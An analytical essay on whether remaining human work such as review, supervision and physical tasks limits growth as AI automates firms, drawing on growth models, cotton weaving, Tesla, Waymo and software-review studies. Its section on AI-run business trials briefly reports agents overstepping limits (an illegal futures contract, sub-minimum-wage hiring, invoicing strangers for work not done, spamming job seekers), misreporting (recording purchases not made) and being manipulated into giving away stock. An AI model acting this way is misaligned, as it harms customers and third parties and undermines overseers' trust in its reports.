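Bayesian Investor disputes the timing in Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. Historically, machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, leaving a long tail of tasks that are slow to automate. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems which can learn many kinds of task have broken this pattern, and expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. On this view, σ between human and machine tasks would soon stop mattering, because people would no longer do the tasks that limit growth. Energy and other physical inputs would become the main constraints.

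This objection does not change the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, and Bayesian Investor expects the same model to give much faster growth with different dates. The historical data could easily have missed a recent change, since they end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry. But the evidence for such a change comes mostly from cognitive work. It includes measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, made by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Bayesian Investor assumes that this progress will extend to physical work and that the main remaining obstacle is ordinary hardware engineering.

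Jones uses self-driving cars as an example of how long the last weak links can take to automate. More than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 competition for driverless vehicles. This is a reason to doubt that an impressive demonstration will lead quickly to full automation, though one slow case does not show that robots will be slow too.

### Physical tasks that may resist automation

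Physical work could also limit growth in Restrepo's model. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the assumption that a finite amount of computing can replace any kind of human work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, and do well at those people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara therefore gives physical tasks a much higher computing requirement (α), which may be infinite for some of them.

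In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can take over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Between those dates people receive about half of all income, and afterwards their share falls to zero. The ten-million-fold gap delays the takeover of physical work by only about 80 years because computing power grows exponentially. If it grew twice as fast, the delay would be about 40 years. The inputs are rough estimates, so the example is better evidence of how the delay depends on growth in computing than of the dates themselves.

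If α is infinite for an essential physical task, people permanently keep a positive share of income, but growth can still continue. Bara assumes σ between cognitive and physical work is exactly one. With that assumption, physical work always receives half the income, and output keeps growing at about half the rate of computing power, or roughly 10% a year, even with a fixed number of equally productive workers. If σ were 0.3, physical work would take up almost all spending as computing became abundant, and growth would fall towards zero unless the workers became more productive or more numerous.

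## Whether a nearly automated firm behaves like a fully automated one

A fully automated firm could copy its whole workforce and spend its profits on more machines without ever having to hire. Some of today's firms seem close to this, with machines doing perhaps 99% of the work, but they still need a few people. Such a firm may grow as fast as a fully automated one for years, then suddenly fall behind when there are no more people to hire.

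### What full automation would allow

In a January 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how clever each AI system will be. He thinks the bigger advantage is that AI workers are digital, so a firm can copy, merge and improve them very quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes this argument from the essay's opening. According to Polymathic's *Bookmark*, a reader's note on the essay, such a firm could copy entire successful teams as well as talented individuals.

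At the insurer, an approver who has spent ten years learning to spot suspicious claims might be able to train a few successors, but a program with the same skill could run on as many computers as the firm can afford.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson calculates how this could affect the growth of a whole economy. In his simplest model, total labour is human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people, and firms can build these machines as fast as they need them. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, other technology improves by 1% a year and the population grows by 1.5% a year. Without intelligent machines, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

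Hanson also considers an economy that is not quite fully automated, because customers attach status to being served by a human. If exclusively human jobs keep a 5% share of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This seems to support the analogy, since the economy still grows about seven times as fast as before.

However, the result depends on assuming that σ is exactly one, so that more machines can always make up for missing people. In Hanson's formula, if the population stopped growing, the doubling time in the 5% case would lengthen by only about a week. If σ were below one, the Baumol effect would hold growth back much more.

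In another version of the model, technology improves with production experience. Cutting human labour's share of output from 25% to 24.1% then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. This version is so sensitive because the parameter values that reproduce past growth already put the economy close to runaway growth. Hanson prefers the first version as more conservative, although it assumes firms can build machines instantly and the machines never wear out.

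### A firm that builds its own machines

A firm whose machines can make more machines illustrates what happens when σ is zero and people are needed in a fixed proportion. Suppose the machines produce output worth half their value each year. The firm reinvests half of this output, which adds 25% to its stock of machines, and 5% wear out, so the stock grows by 20% a year. If new machines start work as soon as the firm finishes them, the stock doubles about every 3.5 years.

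Now suppose that every 100 machines need one person, and that the firm has 100 people and can never get more. If it starts with 1,000 machines, it needs only ten of its people. The table compares it with a fully automated firm that starts with the same machines, measuring output in machines per year:

| Year | Output of the fully automated firm | People needed to match it | Output of the firm with 100 people |
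|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| 5 | 1,360 | 27 | 1,360 |
| 10 | 3,690 | 74 | 3,690 |
| 11.5 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 10,000 | 201 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 27,300 | 546 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 202,000 | 4,034 | 5,000 |

For the first eleven and a half years, the two firms grow at the same rate, and an investor who saw only their output could not tell which one needed people. Then the nearly automated firm runs out of people and its output stops growing. It could keep building machines, but they would stand idle. After 30 years, the fully automated firm produces about 40 times as much.

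The last 1% of the work therefore makes no difference to a long initial expansion, but it determines what happens afterwards. If each person could look after 1,000 machines instead of 100, the expansion would last another eleven and a half years. Machines that reproduce faster would bring the limit closer unless they also needed fewer people. For example, if the stock of machines doubled every year, the firm would reach its limit in a little over three years.

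A fixed human input need not limit the firm. Suppose the only human work is a week that the founder spends each year deciding what to build and how much to reinvest. A week is enough whether the firm has 1,000 machines or a million. The decision still matters a great deal, because the stock of machines grows by 45% a year if the founder reinvests all the output and doesn't grow if the founder reinvests only a tenth. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, makes a related point about whole economies. He argues that people's impatience to consume limits rates of return in today's slow mode of growth, while the world's wealth would limit investment in a possible faster mode.

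The founder's work may not stay fixed in practice. Inc. Russia reports that founders of start-ups that use AI agents have to check the agents, correct their mistakes and keep giving them new tasks. Automation sometimes increases the founders' workload, because more opportunities mean more decisions.

In physical production, AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without complete automation. In its example, a product takes 1,000 motions to make, and a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, could replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device cost a hundredth as much as a robot and worked ten times as fast, the factory would produce 1,000 times as much per dollar spent on equipment. Assembling such unusual machinery is hard to automate, but the essay argues that this matters relatively little because factories do it rarely.

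That is a good argument about a factory that makes more products with the same machinery, but a firm that grows by building new production lines has to assemble each one. A line takes the same amount of assembly work however many products it makes, so the total work grows with the number of lines and could still limit the kind of growth in the table.

### One firm can hire, but an economy cannot

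The firm in the table is unusual because it begins with 90 people it doesn't need and can never hire anyone. Real firms usually keep few spare staff and hire as they grow. To grow a hundredfold, a firm with 100 people and 10,000 machines needs 10,000 people. In a country with 10 million workers, the extra 9,900 are about 0.1% of the workforce, and the firm can probably attract them by paying a little more than other employers.

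Now suppose that 1,000 such firms, which together employ 1% of the workforce, all try to grow a hundredfold. They would need the whole workforce of 10 million, leaving nobody to do any other job. Wages would rise steeply long before then, and some of the firms would have to stop expanding. Even if all other industries automated fully and released their workers, the firms could grow a hundredfold only once. After that, their output could grow only as fast as the workforce, unless each machine needed less human work.

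A single firm can expand by hiring workers away from other employers, but a whole economy using the same technology cannot. A firm can also take customers from its rivals. If an insurer handles 100,000 more claims a year and its competitors handle 90,000 fewer, the industry handles only 10,000 more.

An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes human-level AI as closing the loop of economic growth, because investment in machines could then pay for more machines without needing more people. A firm that is 99% automated has not closed this loop, even if it grows fast, because it still has to hire more people for the remaining work as it expands.

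### Firms with no employees

It is also hard to tell how automated a firm is, because much of the human work behind its products may happen outside the firm. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes a start-up that has a drug in animal testing but no employees. According to an investor who met the founder, AI agents chose the disease, did the research and designed the trial. The article also describes two founders in Helsinki whose AI agent is managing the construction of a biology laboratory, with a budget of roughly $500,000.

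These are impressive examples of automated management, but the laboratory agent buys instruments and instructs contractors, so people presumably still do much of the physical building. Someone also has to look after the animals in the drug tests. A firm with no employees can still depend on many people at its suppliers, and it can expand only as long as those suppliers can find enough workers.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

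Several organisations have put AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how much they can do without people. *Project Vend*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes an early trial. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack.

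The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves, at an hourly rate stated in the agent's instructions, and played the part of its wholesaler.

A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

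People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The agent also had to ask a person before every purchase, because Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay. Staff stepped in when it was about to sign a contract for future onion deliveries, which a 1958 US law forbids, and when it tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Restocking, approving purchases and stopping bad deals are all per-unit inputs, though better models might need less help with the last.

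In the second phase, Anthropic also added another agent as chief executive to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A firm that uses copies of one model to check each other's work may therefore miss errors the copies share.

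Wall Street Journal journalists found more weaknesses when Anthropic let them test the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more confident. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better at running the original machine.

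Around the same time, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another Andon Labs agent by asking it to obtain supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made and ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson said it worked well on a single task. In this case the software, not a shortage of human labor, limited the volume of work.

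Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the products and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people helped sign the lease and get permits, and Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the workers greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

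Luna predicted a profit within three months, but its makers told KTVU this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). After four months the shop had three employees and was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. One worker said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written.

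These losses are weak evidence about AI management, because nobody ran the same shop with a human manager. Four months' rent alone comes to $30,000, and a human might also have struggled to sell candles and art books there. The workers' experience is more informative, because they had to unlock the doors, watch for shoplifters and remember what the manager forgot, and a second shop would need its own people to do the same.

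Andon Labs' café in Stockholm depends even more on people. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that an AI agent handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. The agent ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that it also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no way to get in. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the cash register and the technical equipment.

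Online businesses should need less physical help, and in two trials in 2026, agents ran them almost entirely alone. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working phone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business. The app went from 61 users to 66, but the agent earned no new revenue and spent about $100.

The company then gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer for 72 hours, as described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). None of the models earned anything. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and another sent unwanted emails to hundreds of job seekers. Most of the models chose to be inactive for more than half the time. Running them cost about $2,800, much more than they spent on their businesses.

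These failures suggest that current agents can't be left to find customers on their own, even when no physical work is required. They don't show that the same models could never earn money, because three days is very little time to build a business.

None of these trials measured how human hours changed as sales grew, which is what matters most for scaling. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a planned trial in which the start-up Skyfall would buy a company and give an AI system the authority to double its revenue. If revenue does double, the change in the company's staff would help show whether its human input is per-unit or fixed.

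### Human roles that skill does not explain

Better AI might not remove every human role, because people hold some roles for reasons other than skill. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease and employs its workers because somebody has to be legally responsible. Legal responsibility can be a fixed input, since one company can be responsible for a thousand shops. It becomes a per-unit input if the law requires a person to examine each decision, as some American states do for insurance denials. Even without such a law, a director who risks a lawsuit over every mistake may want more checking as the business grows.

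Ownership usually requires very little work. A shareholder can vote once a year in a firm with ten machines or in one with ten million. Hanson points out that people who own a constant share of capital could become much richer even as wages fell. Owners may slow growth by spending profits instead of reinvesting them, but this does not create a shortage of human labour.

Supervising an agent that the firm does not yet trust can take much more work. Anthropic required a person to approve each purchase because it did not yet trust the agent with money, so the work grew with the number of purchases. After the agent had made good decisions for a long time, a firm could switch to checking a sample of fixed size each month. This is harder to justify if customers can profit by deceiving the agent, since they will keep looking for new ways to do it.

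Work that customers prefer a person to do is the human role most likely to remain necessary for each unit of output. The Niskanen Center essay observes that yoga videos have not replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. If customers want a person's attention, serving twice as many customers takes about twice as many hours of attention. Software could handle the bookings and payments, but the instructor's time would still be limited.

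Competition puts pressure on firms that keep these roles. Petersson warns that companies with almost no people could undercut established ones. If the human role is 1% of costs, a rival that drops it can cut prices by only about 1% without reducing its profit margin. Dropping the role could have a much larger effect on growth. If two firms start at the same size, and the one that keeps the role can find only enough people to grow by 2% a year while its rival grows by 20%, the rival is about five times as large after ten years.

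However, this assumes that the rival can drop the role and keep its customers. If customers pay extra for a human instructor, a studio without one may lose them. If the law requires an approver, every firm under that law faces the same limit, although customers may turn to foreign firms. Firms also have an incentive to keep the role in name while reducing the work, as Cigna did with its doctors' reviews.

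Petersson's forecasts reflect these differences between industries. He estimates that AI could already replace a whole vending-machine company, but would need two more years for a business like Walmart and five for health care, where regulation and physical work are harder to deal with. These are rough guesses, and the shop his own company opened was still losing money in September 2026.

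## Cases from weaving, car making, driverless taxis and software

Nobody tracked human hours against sales in the trials of AI-run shops, but the records of American cotton mills allow a similar comparison over a whole century. The evidence from car factories, driverless taxis and software firms is newer and varies in quality. In each case, it helps to know what work people still did, whether that work grew with output, how much it limited production, and how firms got around the limit.

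### Power looms

An American weaver in 1802 worked one handloom. A weaver in 1902 tended seven or eight power looms and made over 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour (Bessen, 2008, *More Machines or Better Machines?*). The weaving labour needed for a yard of cloth therefore fell by at least 96%.

The first power looms raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle and wound up the finished cloth. Weavers still had to change the bobbin in the shuttle when it ran out of yarn, mend broken threads and free shuttles that got stuck. These jobs come round after a certain length of cloth, however fast the loom runs. In one of Bessen's simulations, the weaver has a regular task each time a loom has used 960 yards of yarn, enough for about 20 inches of cloth, and the task takes 110 seconds. A loom running twice as fast would need the weaver twice as often. In the model,

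weaver's time per yard = sum over all tasks of (time per task / yards between tasks) + watching time per yard

This formula does not include the loom's speed. If watching time per yard stays the same, faster looms raise output per loom but not per weaver. Mill owners could save labour only by making the tasks less frequent or quicker, or by cutting the time weavers spent watching. Like the approver's minute, the weaver's work was a human input required for each unit of output.

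Giving each weaver more looms did not remove this limit either. A weaver who is mending a thread on one loom cannot restart another, so other stopped looms stay idle until the weaver is free, much as claims wait for an approver. Bessen simulated this queue and estimated the elasticity of substitution between looms and weavers at about 0.11. If looms stopped at perfectly regular intervals, the elasticity would be zero, because beyond a certain number of looms per weaver, extra looms would only add idle time.

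Yet the number of looms per weaver rose sevenfold. Wages more than doubled over the century while the cost of a loom stayed roughly the same, but with so low an elasticity this explains an increase of only about 12%. Inventions explain more. The weft fork, for example, stopped the loom when the yarn broke or ran out. Without it, the loom ran on with no yarn, and the weaver had to wind it back, sometimes by hundreds of passes of the shuttle. Bessen estimates that the major inventions together account for about a doubling of looms per weaver. (He gets this by subtracting the percentage gain in output per loom from the gain in output per weaver. Dividing one by the other would give an increase of only about a fifth.)

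Much of the remaining increase came from the weavers' own skill. A new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, because beginners worked slowly, caused faults and noticed them late. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), the published version of the study, concludes that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms. Human productivity at the remaining tasks therefore varied greatly, although many models of automation treat it as nearly constant.

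Mills also hired more weavers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If mills had supplied all of that growth, they would have needed more than three times as much labour. Cloth was expensive at first, so most people owned little of it, and each fall in price brought many new purchases. Employment in an industry grows as long as demand grows faster than output per worker.

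Eventually most people had the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts raised sales very little. Over 300,000 production workers made woven fabrics in the United States in 1958, and 16,000 did in 2011. Foreign competition took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

In Britain, weaving became a bottleneck after machines improved spinning. Cheap yarn raised the number of handloom weavers from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and power looms then replaced them. The economist David Ricardo saw the consequences while serving on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think this probably helped change his mind about whether machinery was good for workers. The case shows that a human bottleneck can create jobs for decades but also give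 inventors a strong reason to remove it.

### Tesla's Model 3 line and a factory that runs unattended

At Tesla in 2018, the machines were the bottleneck and people helped to relieve it. The company had planned a highly automated production line for its Model 3 car and expected to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but it first reached that rate in the last week of June 2018. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told CBS News in April 2018 that a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" had not worked and that Tesla had removed it. He wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated".

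Tesla brought in more workers and set up another, much less automated assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. Musk told investors that a robot meant to place fibreglass mats on battery packs had trouble picking up the soft material, which human hands could do easily. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped fitting them, so it needed neither a person nor a robot for the task.

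Each car needed some of the manual assembly that Tesla added, so this labor was a per-unit input. But Tesla changed its conveyors, staffing and product design at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the delay of roughly six months. The episode is also weak evidence that cars need human assembly, because the robots failed at particular jobs, with 2018 technology, during a rushed launch.

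The Japanese robot maker FANUC had run a much more automated factory years earlier. In 2003 the magazine *Business 2.0* reported that robots there built about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. FANUC had the advantage of making standard products from parts that it could design for robots to handle.

People still designed FANUC's products, maintained its equipment and took the finished robots away. The work of removing robots grows with output, even if nobody has to be present while the machines run. At 50 robots a day, 1,500 would accumulate in 30 days. If each unattended run ended when storage was full, doubling the factory's speed would shorten the run to 15 days unless FANUC also added storage. A month without people therefore shows that the machines needed little supervision, but it is a poor measure of how much human work each robot requires.

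### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi replaces the driver's continuous work with occasional remote help. *Advice, not control* (2026), by Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, describes how this works. Remote assistants answer requests from cars that are unsure about something, rather than watching the cars continuously. The software can accept or reject their advice. A separate team in the United States handles harder situations, such as collisions and talking to emergency services.

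Waymo told Congress that its staff do not drive the cars remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done this only in training.

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which comes to at most 1.8 minutes per ride, or one hour for every 340 miles. The time they spend helping must be shorter, because they also wait for requests. These figures exclude the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

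Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, said in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. It had recently taken its driverless cars off the road after an accident. At those rates, assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time if each car in difficulty needed one assistant's full attention. The New York Times had reported a much higher ratio of 1.5 operations workers per car, but that figure covered a much larger group of staff than the remote assistants.

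Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per assistant and Waymo's 43 come from different companies, cars and streets, so they cannot be treated as a trend. Waymo gave a ratio for only one date, so its figures do not show whether assistants became responsible for more cars as the fleet grew. More frequent figures on requests for help would be useful, and Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies for them in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, according to Markey, none of the seven disclosed how often assistants intervene.

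Remote help is a per-unit input if each car asks for help at a steady rate per mile. At Waymo's ratio, a fleet of 300,000 cars would need about 7,000 assistants on duty at once. Covering every hour of the week with people who each work 40 hours would take about 29,000 employees, or about one for every ten cars. The job requires much less training than air traffic control, and Waymo widens its hiring pool by also employing assistants abroad. A shortage of assistants therefore seems unlikely to limit such a fleet's size for a long time, even if the software never improves.

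Sudden demand for help is a bigger problem. Suppose each car needs half a minute of help every hour. With 3,000 cars, 25 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average, and most cars would get an answer almost immediately. But if 1,000 cars needed half a minute of help at the same moment, the assistants could help 140 a minute, and the last car would wait about seven minutes. A taxi that stops for seven minutes at a busy junction can block other traffic, including other taxis.

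In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but some cars still requested confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests had created a backlog and that slow responses had added to congestion. It temporarily suspended its service and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

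Sharing assistants among thousands of cars works well as long as the cars run into trouble independently, but a power cut, a flood or a software fault can affect all of them at once. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so the company has a strong reason to reduce the number of questions instead.

### A software company that doubled its output

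In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds them to the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

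The average active developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. In their preferred analysis, He and colleagues compare changes in each developer's output with changes in coworkers' output in the same month, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Other methods gave smaller average effects, one of which was statistically consistent with no effect. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

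The increase does not seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they might to meet a numerical target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most about a fifth of the gain. However, longer code is not necessarily more useful, and the researchers had no direct measure of what the changes achieved.

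The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed a great deal as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

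Together, these shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of pull requests with written human comments grew about 1.7-fold. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, so each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before. He and colleagues also find that the median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

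Careful review thus behaved like an input needed for each unit of output, and its supply barely kept up with the number of reviewers. The company was still able to double its output because it no longer required careful review.

Review slowed the pull requests that still went through it. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped careful review.

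The available quality measures did not deteriorate sharply. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix after submitting AI-written code. The share of pull requests the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%. These measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They may also look better when review is lighter, because unnoticed faults do not lead to reversals or fixes. The data are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against slower damage.

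The company was an unusually favourable place for this experiment. It did not limit spending on its main AI tools, and monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer collections of code but by only about 12% in those created before 2022, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Other firms may have more old code and less freedom to skip human checks.

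Public software projects show similar signs of reduced review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no detectable AI involvement. Some of this decline could reflect longer code rather than less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many small open-source projects have few available reviewers, so these figures don't directly show what happens in companies.

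### From writing code to releasing software

The company's target ended at merged code, so its figures do not show whether customers got more or better software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the work through to release. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They found that the tools raised coding activity, measured in commits (saved bundles of related changes), by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%.

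The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. The table gives the estimated effects, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, of autocomplete and of agents that write code while a developer supervises:

| Output | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
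| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The 180% gain in commits and the 30% gain in releases are not quite comparable. The commit figure includes work by agents that work without continuous supervision. The release figure leaves them out because they could not release software themselves and the researchers could not isolate their contribution. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 145%, still far more than the gain in releases. The average also combines very different results for different tools. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly changed among users of two other supervised agents, though the people who chose each tool may also have differed.

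Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 75% on the previous stage's output. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if nothing else improved.

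Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, well above that ceiling. The researchers attribute this to the agents also helping with later stages, which relieves some of the bottleneck that autocomplete left in place. If tools later take over testing and release, the gap between code and finished software could narrow considerably.

The estimate of 0.25 is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for whole economies, but it does not independently test whether human work is the limit. Demirer and colleagues assume that human effort stays fixed and is the limiting input at every stage, then find the elasticity that fits. They call their model highly stylized and treat the estimate as suggestive.

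Several other explanations fit the gap between commits and releases:

- A release has no fixed size. A team that publishes an update every month can put twice as much into each one without publishing more often, in which case the number of releases understates the growth in output.
- The extra changes may be worth less. Once coding is cheap, developers can try ideas and make minor improvements that were not worth the effort before, and they may sensibly abandon many of them.
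- Releases may lag behind. The effect on releases builds up gradually after adoption, so a study that ends after 30 weeks could miss part of it.
- Users may not want more software. A developer with a finished product and a stable group of customers has little reason to release new versions more often just because code is cheaper.

AI tools also tend to write longer code, which inflates the line count and probably explains some of the steep drop between the first two rows of the table. It explains the drop from commits to releases less convincingly, especially as the average commit did not get smaller after adoption.

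Demand matters even more after release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome browser extensions increased too. Yet total use of each month's new releases during their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings in that period rose from about 79% to 86%.

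The new apps might be poor because people still have to test them and work out what users want. Or they might be good but undiscovered, since users have limited time and app stores are crowded. The researchers cannot tell which. If good apps are going undiscovered, more programmers or reviewers would not help, because the scarce human input would be customers' attention.

Evidence that code waits for people would help distinguish a human bottleneck from weak demand. If reviewers limit output, finished code should pile up before review, and adding reviewers should increase the number of releases. A study by He and colleagues found such delays at one company but did not count its releases, while Demirer and colleagues counted releases without measuring how long code waited for people. Human review therefore probably explains part of the 30% figure, but nobody has shown how much.

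### The four cases side by side

These cases are not a representative sample. Tesla's production line became famous because it failed in public, and FANUC's factory because so few people worked in it. Cotton weaving attracts historians because it grew so much, and the software company had unusually large AI budgets. Journalists and researchers have less reason to describe a firm where a few people look after many machines and nothing remarkable happens. The number of cases in which people became a bottleneck is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is.

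| Case | What did people still do? | Did that work grow with output? | What was the measured effect on scale? | How did firms relax the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | Changed bobbins, mended threads, watched looms | Yes, but the work per yard fell by at least 96% | Output per weaver-hour rose over 25-fold, and employment still grew | Better looms, more skilled weavers and more hiring |
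| Car making (Tesla) | Assembled parts that robots handled badly | Yes, for each car | Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week about six months late, mainly because of problems with automation | Fewer conveyors, more workers and a simpler product |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | Answered cars' requests for help | Probably, but no company has published the trend | About 43 cars per assistant, with delays when many cars asked at once | Shared assistants and software that needs to ask less often |
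| Software | Reviewed, tested and released code | Yes, if people check every change | Pull requests per developer rose 2.09 times at one company, and releases rose 30% in a wider study | AI review, quicker approvals and fewer human checks |

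## Where human input sits in AI research done with AI

AI laboratories are software companies too, and much of their code also waits for human review. Unlike most companies, though, a laboratory can use its product to make the next version, so a better model helps researchers build one that is better still. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI could keep improving faster and faster without any extra researchers or computers. Whether the remaining human work prevents this depends on which steps people still do and whether that work has to grow as AI does more of the research.

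### The steps of the loop

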